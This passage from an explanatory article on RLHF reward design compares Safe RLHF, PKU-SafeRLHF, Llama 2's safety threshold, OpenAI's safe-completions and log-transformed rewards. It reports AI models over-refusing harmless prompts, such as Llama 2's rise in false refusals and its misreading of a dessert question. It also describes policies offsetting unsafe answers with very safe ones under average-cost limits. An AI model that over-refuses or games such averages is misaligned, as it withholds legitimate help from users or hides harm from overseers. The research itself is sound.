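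A cautious score penalizes disagreement rather than harm. A joke that divides raters would lose points even if it endangers nobody, while a confidently worded medical error that almost no rater notices would have a narrow range of scores and lose very little. The test of helpfulness used ordinary requests and did not measure over-refusal on sensitive ones.

### What later work has made of the result

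Later papers largely accept the Borda result and examine whether Borda count is a good way to combine people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* observes that it favors responses many people find acceptable over those that fewer people support strongly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that a model may seem like "the safe average" partly because of the loss, not only because of safety training.

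In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, six raters in ten value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nine in ten value a blander response at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values a third response at 2. The first response has by far the highest average and wins a majority against each of the others, but the bland one has the highest Borda count. The same rule can therefore favor a bland answer that few people dislike, as well as a dangerous one that few people object to. Favoring bland answers could be a second source of evasiveness, besides the missing examples that Bai and colleagues identified.

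Training the policy can make the effect more extreme. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that without a drift penalty, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count. When majority preferences form a cycle, always giving the same response hides raters' lack of an agreed favorite. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several models proposed to replace Bradley-Terry because single scores cannot represent such cycles.

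Other researchers want the reward to represent average value. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem shows that under certain conditions on rational choice and equal treatment, a group's preferences must follow the sum of its members' valuations. Such a reward would count the 20 objectors' −40 in full. But votes alone aren't enough to determine averages, so any method that aims for averages has to make assumptions about how strongly people feel, or ask them.

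*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model, has the same problem because it still relies on an implicit difference in reward and has no theory of whose preferences count.

Anthropic knew which question each worker had answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer with that information can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. Researchers at Peking University did this in 2023.

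## Peking University's separate labels for help and harm

Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness in some conversations and harm in others, so no pair in that data has both labels. A group at Peking University collected both labels for every pair, first in BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same labeling scheme to train a language model with one score for helpfulness, another for harm, and a limit on the average harm score.

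### Three labels for the same responses

Workers first read each response together with its prompt and marked it safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only one marked safe.

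The safe-or-unsafe label distinguishes a response that wins the harmlessness ranking because it is safe from one that wins only because the other response is worse. Collecting every label on the same pairs also shows where the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings favor different responses, and it avoids the hidden context in Anthropic's pooled data.

Dai and colleagues separated the questions mainly because they thought the tension between help and harm confused workers. To check, they had workers give a single overall preference on responses from the first round of training. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on this question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers' approval rate for the labels in spot checks also fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

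Workers may have agreed less because the question confused them, or because they understood it but weighted harm differently. Asking separate questions keeps that difference in weighting out of the labels, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up to reduce harm. In Safe RLHF, the developer decides. Dai and colleagues also found that workers could struggle with artificially separated criteria, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the two rankings.

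These workers agreed slightly more about helpfulness than about safety, whereas the three students in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark agreed much more about harmlessness. So any extra weight that harm gains from agreement alone depends on the dataset.

### How the cost model gets its zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm labels train the cost model, which gives each response a cost C. For a pair in which workers found response 1 more harmful than response 2, the loss is

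−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁ × C₁) − ln σ(s₂ × C₂),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss turned upside down, so that the more harmful response gets the higher score. The second and third terms push each unsafe response above zero and each safe one below it.

Dai and colleagues justify the last two terms by imagining a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a real response with cost C is judged more harmful than the imagined one with probability σ(C − 0), or σ(C). An unsafe label counts as judging the real response more harmful, and a safe label counts as judging it less harmful. Nobody has to write the imagined response, because the formula uses only its cost.

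Suppose two safe responses have costs of −1 and −3. The three loss terms are then 0.13, 0.31 and 0.05. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.13, as it would with any Bradley-Terry reward, but raises the other two to 4.02 and 2.13. The safe-or-unsafe labels therefore fix the zero point, which ordinary preference pairs leave arbitrary.

The size of a cost is harder to interpret, because safe-or-unsafe labels record how many workers object to a response, not how strongly they object. The harmlessness rankings can partly correct this, since workers can rank a subtle but deadly error as more harmful than an obvious insult. However, the loss includes no measure of severity.

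The zero point is also only as reliable as the cost model's classification. The model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. In every round, it ordered about three-quarters of pairs correctly by harm. When Dai and colleagues instead used a plain safety classifier's score as the cost, harm fell much less, which suggests that the rankings add useful information beyond the safe-or-unsafe label.

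### A limit on average cost

Ideally, the policy would maximize helpfulness and never write a response with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues start from that goal but consider it too hard to guarantee for every possible response. They replace it with a limit on the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective compactly as the average of

reward − λ × (cost − limit),

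where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. The drift penalty still applies.

As the policy trains, the algorithm keeps a running average of the costs of its responses. When the average is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the average is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can concentrate on being helpful. The exact rule is

new λ = old λ × e^(α × old λ × (average cost − limit)),

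where α sets the speed. With α at 0.04 and λ at 1, an average cost 2 units above the limit raises λ by about 8%, and one 2 units below lowers it by about 8%. The training loss is also divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half of the total weight, and at λ = 3, cost gets three-quarters.

Dai and colleagues chose these settings:

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Speed α |
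|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

### The multiplier is a harm weight

The objective has the same form as the rater's valuation h − w × c, with λ in place of the harm weight w. No worker in this scheme says how much help is worth giving up to avoid harm, so λ has to be set some other way.

Suppose that for one kind of request, the policy can give either a detailed answer with a cost of 3 or a refusal with a cost of −6. Before training, it gives each half the time. For simplicity, this example sets the drift penalty β to 1 and ignores the division by 1 + λ. If the detailed answer's reward is 5 higher than the refusal's, its log-odds after training are 5 − 9λ, and λ settles where the average cost equals the limit.

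| Reward lead of the detailed answer | Limit | Share of detailed answers | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 67% | 0.48 |
| 5 | −3 | 33% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | 67% | 1.03 |
| 10 | −3 | 33% | 1.19 |

Tightening the limit raises the harm weight, as a developer would expect. Doubling the reward lead also roughly doubles the weight, even though nobody's opinion of the harm has changed, because a higher-reward answer needs a larger weight to hold it to the same share.

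Changing the costs doesn't always change the policy. If the cost model had learned costs of 6 and −12, perhaps because workers agreed more, then with a limit of 0 the final λ would be half as large and the policy would still give the detailed answer 67% of the time. Workers decide which responses have costs above zero and how far apart those costs are, and by setting the limit, the developer decides how much help the policy gives up.

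A developer can also write the trade-off directly into the labels. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, start from a helpfulness ranking and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response, then calculate a target for how strongly the policy should favor the more helpful one:

1.5 × (1 if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful response is safe).

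Before a small adjustable shift, the target is 1.5 when only the more helpful response is safe, 1 when both are safe, 0 when neither is, and −0.5 when only the less helpful response is safe. Because that last target is negative, the policy learns to prefer the safe response, however much more helpful the other one is. The researchers chose this ranking themselves.

In Peking University's tests on a Mistral model, DPO on a simple mix of helpfulness and safety data scored 39.7 for harmlessness in written responses. The university's method scored 95.2 but was slightly less helpful (13.3 against DPO's 14.7, on a separate scale). IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss like the one in the university's method, scored 89.8 for harmlessness, apparently on the same mix. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the form of the loss and only a few points from the labeling formula.

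### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with their own version of Alpaca-7B, an early open model trained to follow instructions, and put it through three rounds of training. Each round had new responses, new labels, new reward and cost models, and a new run of constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data.

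Workers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared the two models' responses head to head, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original. When GPT-4 judged, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

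These gains are large enough that the model probably did not just learn to refuse everything. But they were measured against a weak 2023 model that gave harmful answers about half the time, on prompts the same team had assembled. The paper does not report over-refusal separately, so the final model may still have refused some requests it could have answered safely.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward − ν × cost with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. With ν at 0.5 or below, training improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and with ν at 5 or above, it did the opposite. The models trained with ν at 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

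In theory, though, a fixed weight can reach any policy that a moving multiplier can. Apart from a rescaling of the drift penalty, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also best for a fixed weight equal to the final λ. Seven widely spaced weights could easily have missed that value. If the fixed-weight runs used the formula as printed, without dividing by 1 + ν, a weight of 100 would also have overwhelmed the drift penalty.

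GPT-4 judged this comparison. For harmlessness, it was instructed to favor responses that also followed the user's instructions and to look for more helpful information once a response was safe, so the harmlessness results partly reflect helpfulness. The experiment is decent evidence that developers who use the multiplier don't need to search for a good weight by hand, but weaker evidence that changing the weight during training produces a better model than the right constant weight would.

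### Single labels and separate labels on the same pairs

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset from the same group, contains about 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference labels. Like the earlier dataset, it has separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also has single labels in which annotators weighed the two themselves, so their trade-offs can be studied more directly. Language models wrote most of the prompts and were told to make them harmful, so the two rankings should conflict for many pairs.

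The dataset also expands the harm categories to 19 and gives every unsafe response a severity level:

- Minor harm is slight or short-lived, breaks no law, and people can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm may seriously injure or even kill individuals, and needs help from professionals or the government.
- Severe harm threatens whole groups and needs a national or international response.

Of the unsafe responses, 13.5% were minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. The severity thresholds are quite high, since a response that could lead to one person's death may count as only moderate.

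Ji and colleagues trained three versions of Alpaca on each kind of label and compared every trained model with its own starting point.

| Starting model | Single labels: wins on helpfulness | Single labels: wins on harmlessness | Separate labels: wins on helpfulness | Separate labels: wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
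| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every comparison, although the difference in harmlessness was tiny for Alpaca1. Ji and colleagues attribute this to both the separate labels and the constrained training, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of either, because they used ordinary RLHF with the single labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. The single labels also produced large gains in harmlessness, so the annotators must have given harm some weight. In the 2023 experiment, single labels improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

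How much weight annotators gave to harm depends on how they labeled the conflicting pairs, where one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. In an illustration in the paper, a user asks for effective poisons, and the answer that complies is labeled more helpful but the refusal is preferred overall. This is only one example, and Ji and colleagues used the overall labels to train models, not to estimate a weight for harm. Buyl and colleagues found that the overall labels in Peking University's data were about as close to helpfulness as to safety. If that reflects how often the labels match, annotators must have chosen the safer answer in about half of the conflicting pairs, because on every other pair the overall label matches both separate labels or neither.

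A regression on the released labels could estimate the weight directly. For each pair, let H be +1 if response A is more helpful and −1 if B is, and let S be +1 if A is safer and −1 if B is. Then fit

P(the single label favors A) = σ(a × H + b × S),

where b/a is the harm weight, measured in labels. Suppose annotators choose the safer response in 60% of conflicting pairs, and choose the response that is both safer and more helpful in 95% of the others. Then b − a is 0.41 and a + b is 2.94, which gives a = 1.27, b = 1.67 and a harm weight of 1.32.

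This number would not by itself be evidence of negativity bias, because one harmlessness label might stand for a bigger difference than one helpfulness label, especially with prompts written to be dangerous. Using the severity levels to replace S with separate terms for minor, moderate and severe harm would show whether the weight grows with severity. Another term, for a response that is both more helpful and unsafe, could capture the extra deduction that negativity dominance predicts. A sudden change where one response crosses from safe to unsafe would suggest that annotators treat safety as a requirement rather than something to trade against helpfulness.

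Even a careful estimate of the weight given to harm would describe only these annotators under these working conditions. Before choosing between responses, they were asked to mark harm categories and severity on a page that also showed GPT-4's safety verdict and its reasons. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters' overall scores were more closely tied to faults when they had a checklist, so annotators who saw only the two responses might well give harm less weight.

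### When safe answers pay for dangerous ones

In the example of the detailed answer and the refusal, a limit of 0 on average cost allowed the policy to give the unsafe answer two-thirds of the time, because each refusal, with a cost of −6, offset two unsafe answers with a cost of 3 each. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are unsafe.

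They show that this can happen in training, using a model whose average cost was already below the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, as expected from the multiplier rule, which lowers λ when the average cost is below the limit.

In Dai and colleagues' final model, 2.45% of responses were harmful, which suggests that a stricter limit can keep compensation small in practice. The objection still applies to those responses, because a limit on the average doesn't prevent the few that remain from being the worst ones.

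Peng and colleagues' remedy is to count only costs above zero. A response with a cost of −10 then contributes 0, the same as one with a cost of −1, so it can't offset a harmful response. In their example the average becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe responses from the model that had been stuck. The rule should also discourage needless caution, because making a safe response even safer brings no benefit in training. It resembles an extreme form of loss aversion, since it counts harm on one side of a reference point and ignores it on the other, but engineers chose this asymmetry for a practical reason.

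In this version, the raters have even less influence over the harm weight. A limit of zero on the costs above zero allows no unsafe responses, but a language model almost always has some small chance of writing one. With the earlier numbers, the logarithm of the odds of the detailed answer becomes 5 − 3λ. Reducing that answer's share to 1% requires a λ of 3.2, and reducing it to 0.1% requires 4.0. No finite λ reduces it to zero, so λ keeps rising until the developer stops training.

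### Limits on the worst responses

A limit on average cost is also weak because developers estimate the average from a sample. If 400 responses have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.25, so the true average could easily be above 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes training that gives a probabilistic guarantee that the limit holds. This protects against a sample that happens to look safe, but safe responses can still offset dangerous ones because the guarantee applies to the average.

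A stricter approach measures the worst responses separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. The paper applies it to low rewards, but it works equally well for high costs. Suppose 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −6 and five have a cost of 10. The average cost is −5.2, well below even the limit of −3 in Safe RLHF's later rounds, but the average over the worst 5% is 10. Conditional value-at-risk gives each of those five responses 20 times the weight it has in an ordinary average and leaves out the other 95.

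In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole range of harm scores. They aim for the trained policy to score lower than the starting policy at every rank, from its safest responses to its most harmful. Developers can put more weight on the harmful end, and the researchers suggest that a medical service might want much more weight there than a general assistant. They report that their models were about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF and more harmless, including on HarmBench, a benchmark outside the training data.

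The weighting matters because the constraint that Chittepu and colleagues train on adds up the improvements at ranks where the new policy has lower costs and ignores the ranks where its costs are higher. Suppose the starting policy has three equally common kinds of response with costs of −2, 0 and 3, and the new policy has costs of −8, −1 and 6. The improvements are 6 and 1, which average 2.33 over the three ranks. If the constraint requires an improvement of 2, the new policy passes, although the cost of its worst responses has doubled. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't certify improvement at every rank. The policy would fail if all the weight were on the highest-cost third. The constraint also compares the new policy with the starting policy, not with zero, so a policy that began with very harmful responses could improve by the required amount and still be unsafe.

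Developers may not have to fix the harm weight during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. Two services could then run the same model with different harm weights.

All of the cost-based limits depend on the cost model to identify the worst responses. Ji and colleagues give some reason to trust it, since they found that its scores followed people's safety grades, with zero close to where people drew the line between safe and unsafe. But if annotators miss a danger and mark a harmful response as safe, a stricter limit won't help.

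## Llama 2 and GPT-5: two rules for combining safety and helpfulness

Peking University's method limits the average harm over many responses. Meta and OpenAI combine a safety score and a helpfulness score for each response separately, so a very safe answer to one user can't make up for a dangerous answer to another. Meta's rule, from July 2023, uses only one of the two scores, while OpenAI's, from August 2025, multiplies them.

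### Meta's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained its open language model of that name. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better the chosen one was. For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behavior and used guidelines to pick the safer response. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It expected that a single model would struggle to judge responses while also having to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

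Annotators also labeled the responses in the safety data as safe or unsafe. In 18% of pairs the chosen response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. Many of the excluded labels were probably mistakes, since they went against the instructions. But it is doubtful that people in general prefer safer responses, since voters on Chatbot Arena overwhelmingly chose the less safe response when the other one refused a toxic request.

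Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, whose training data included some safety pairs, agreed with annotators on 62.8% of Meta's safety test pairs, nearly as many as the safety reward model (64.5%). The gap was wider on helpfulness pairs, where the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

### A threshold at 0.15

Both models give scores between 0 and 1. Meta combined them as follows:

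- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Meta then reversed the logistic function that had kept the scores between 0 and 1, rescaled the results to a standard range, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

On a tagged prompt, the weight on harm is effectively unlimited, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. On an untagged prompt, harm has no weight once a response passes the threshold, except through whatever the helpfulness model has learned about safety. Anthropic similarly used two labeling tasks, in which workers judged either helpfulness or harm.

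Meta chose the 0.15 threshold by checking the safety model against annotators' labels. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe responses scored that low. On untagged prompts, the other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score. The tags should cover many of these cases, so the threshold is mainly a backup for risky prompts that Meta failed to tag.

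One of the paper's examples shows how much the tag can change a response's reward. A user asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme, a type of investment fraud, set it up. A detailed answer scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt is tagged, the answer's reward is its safety score of 0.21, and a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 would easily beat it. Without the tag, the answer passes the safety threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score of 0.98.

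The rule also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. The reward model can't measure safety that precisely. At low scores, the rule can rank an unsafe answer above a needless refusal. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.07 gets 0.07, while an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, because the rule compares one response's helpfulness score with the other's safety score.

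### What more safety data did to Llama 2

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affected the model. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, average scores from the safety model rose considerably, and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

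These are reward-model scores, so they don't measure how many violations the extra data prevented. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish and got a safety score of 0.53. The model trained with all the safety data misread the harmless question, warned against sexual activity with a pan, and got 0.92. Some of the improvement in the average score could have come from refusals like this one.

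Meta measured false refusals separately, using a classifier that detected refusals of legitimate requests. On its ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, it rose from 15% to 27%. That is roughly 25 more refusals, too many to be due to chance, and testing only the ordinary prompts would have missed almost all of the problem.

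### OpenAI's safety and helpfulness scores

Until GPT-5, OpenAI mostly trained its models to decide whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One sounds like an engineering exercise, while the other sounds more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second outright.

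The alternative, called safe-completion, is based on what the response contains. OpenAI's old policy on illegal behavior depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. Intent still matters when a user openly states a plan to hurt someone. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

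Training has two stages. First, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy and writes an answer in one of three ways: a full answer, a partial answer without usable detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. A second model removes unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to produce the remaining ones from the prompt alone. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each response earns

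reward = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1.

The safety score measures how well a response follows the policy. Full compliance scores 1, a severe or clear violation scores 0, and a borderline violation of low severity scores in between. Severity therefore affects the reward only in milder cases, because making a response more dangerous doesn't lower its reward further once its safety score is 0.

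A response can earn a high helpfulness score either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The second way is essential to the rule because, if only direct help counted, a refusal would have h = 0 and earn the same reward as a severe violation, so training would not favor the refusal.

### One request under four rules

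Suppose a model can respond to a risky request in four ways, with these invented scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal sum | Product | Threshold, untagged prompt | Threshold, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Careless partial answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.40 | **0.8** | 0.5 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.5** | **0.54** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
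| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | **1.0** |

The equal sum and the product both favor the careful partial answer, but Meta's rule never does. On an untagged prompt, the careless answer passes the threshold and wins on helpfulness. On a tagged prompt, the refusal wins on safety. A threshold of 0.6 would make the careful answer win on the untagged prompt, but many more responses, including safe ones, would then be scored on safety alone.

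In a weighted sum, h + w × s, the result depends on w. The careful answer beats the refusal when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.2 + w, which means w must be below 4. It beats the careless answer when w is above 0.5. In this example, a developer who wants careful partial answers could therefore use a weighted sum with any w between 0.5 and 4, instead of multiplying h and s as OpenAI does.

When the reward is helpfulness (h) times safety (s), the weight on harm varies by response. Raising safety by a small amount δ adds h × δ to the reward, and raising helpfulness by δ adds s × δ, so safety counts h/s times as much as helpfulness. This ratio is highest for responses that are helpful but unsafe and lowest for those that are safe but barely helpful. It is 9 for the full answer, 1.6 for the careless one, 0.67 for the careful one and 0.2 for the refusal.

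A developer can also shift the balance by changing what counts as helpful. If the refusal explained the danger well and pointed to a good legal alternative, the helpfulness model might score it 0.7 instead of 0.2. Its product would then be 0.70, higher than that of the careful partial answer.

### Safe-completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training in a controlled experiment, using two models that differed only in the kind of safety training they received. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these models also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity.

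A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. A dual-use request could be legitimate, but a detailed answer could help someone do harm. The model also marked each response safe or unsafe and graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| User's intent | Controlled experiment: safety | Controlled experiment: helpfulness | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
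| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | Similar | Up more than 1 point | Up 10 percentage points |

GPT-5 was also more helpful than o3 in all three groups.

The helpfulness scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and useful alternatives or a partial answer 3. A model can gain a point or more by adding an explanation to a refusal, so the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts does not mean that the model helped people do harm. Because the reward had encouraged such explanations, the gain partly confirms that the training worked as intended.

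Grading helpfulness only on safe responses also affects the comparison. For example, a refusal-trained model might fully answer half of a set of dual-use prompts and flatly refuse the rest. If all its full answers are unsafe, the helpfulness average excludes them, and the model scores 1 however useful those answers were. The figures therefore measure how helpful each model was when it stayed within the policy, not how much help users lost because the model followed it.

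The small gain on benign prompts suggests that the model did not become safer by refusing more ordinary requests. But an average helpfulness grade is a weaker test of over-refusal than Meta's set of harmless prompts with alarming words, because a few refusals among many good answers could barely change the average.

When the new models broke the policy, the results were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The reasoning model graded severity without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point, but the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of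 low severity.

OpenAI also had three to five people compare each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, without showing them the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 won 56% of the helpfulness comparisons to o3's 32%. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion scored 90% to 87% on safety and won 53% to 30% on helpfulness. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, but its automated grades agreed with the outside reviewers, which makes the main result more credible.

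The result also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that users preferred partial compliance to a refusal. Unlike the partial answers in that experiment, the GPT-5 answer that OpenAI published begins with a notice of what it leaves out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals to safe, informative answers. Its own method is more conservative because it keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

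### Adding logarithms instead of scores

Researchers at Google, the University of Chicago and Stanford University had already found a general way to make addition behave like multiplication. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by calling a response "good" on some criterion if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function, r is the reward and r_ref is the reference response's reward. They replace each reward with the logarithm of that probability:

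u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product. So if raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both.

In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria. Another has a 45% chance on the first criterion and a 99% chance on the second. The ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards add up to 4.39 for each response, so training would favor neither. The chances of beating the reference on both criteria are 81% and 45%, so training with the transformed reward favors the first response by a factor of 1.8 (with the drift penalty β at 1).

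The transformation also gives bad scores more influence than good ones. A response 5 units below the reference gets about −5, one level with it gets −0.69, and one 5 units above gets almost 0. Raising a very poor response's score by one unit therefore adds nearly a full unit of reward, while the same increase for an excellent response adds almost nothing. This limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting quirks of the reward model to raise an already high score.

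A product and a sum of logarithms rank any two individual responses in the same order, but their averages can rank two styles of answer differently when the safety of one style varies. Suppose a style of answer always has a helpfulness score of 0.9, but its safety score is 1 only 80% of the time and 0.01 the rest of the time. Its average product is 0.72, higher than the careful partial answer's 0.54. With logarithms, its average is −1.03, lower than the careful answer's −0.62. The rankings differ because OpenAI's product rule limits the penalty for the worst responses, whereas the logarithmic penalty keeps growing as the safety score approaches zero.

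The method needs a sensible reference for each prompt, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. In tests on helpfulness, a fixed reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the unchanged rewards. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. When they combined both criteria, they estimated the reference levels from the starting model's responses to each prompt.

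Choosing a reference is another way to set the harm weight. Suppose a response has a harmlessness reward of 2. Raising it to 3 adds 0.08 to the transformed reward if the reference is 0, but 0.62, nearly eight times as much, if the reference is 3. Wang and colleagues avoid weighting the sum because they see no clear meaning in the weights, but the developer makes much the same choice by setting the references.

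They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Models trained with it beat the starting model's typical response on both criteria at once more often than models trained on the best of nine weighted sums. When they trained on harmlessness alone, the transformation also led to fewer stock suggestions to see a therapist, lawyer or other professional, which Bai and colleagues had noticed in Anthropic's early models. These 2024 results rely on automated judges.

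The assumption that the judgments are independent is questionable. In Hosking and colleagues' study, annotators found more factual errors in irrelevant responses. If raters who approve of a response on one criterion also tend to approve of it on the other, the product underestimates the share who approve on both. With 80% approval on each, independence implies that 64% approve on both, but the true share could be as high as 80%.

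### A steeper penalty for very low scores

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar curve from economics. Economists often assume that a loaf of bread matters far more to a starving person than to someone with a full pantry. Applied to rewards, raising a dangerously low safety score should matter more than raising one that is already good.

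They tried a range of settings and chose the ones that gave the best win rates. With those settings, a harmlessness reward r becomes

2r if r is zero or below, and ln(r + 1) if r is above zero.

The helpfulness reward is unchanged. Suppose response A has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a harmlessness reward of −3, while response B has 0.5 for each. Each response's rewards add up to 1. After the transformation, A's total is 4 − 6 = −2 and B's is 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91.

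The doubled penalty below zero probably resembles loss aversion, for which Tversky and Kahneman found a median coefficient of 2.25, only by coincidence. The factor of 2 came from a search over a few values, and nobody measured how people feel about harm.

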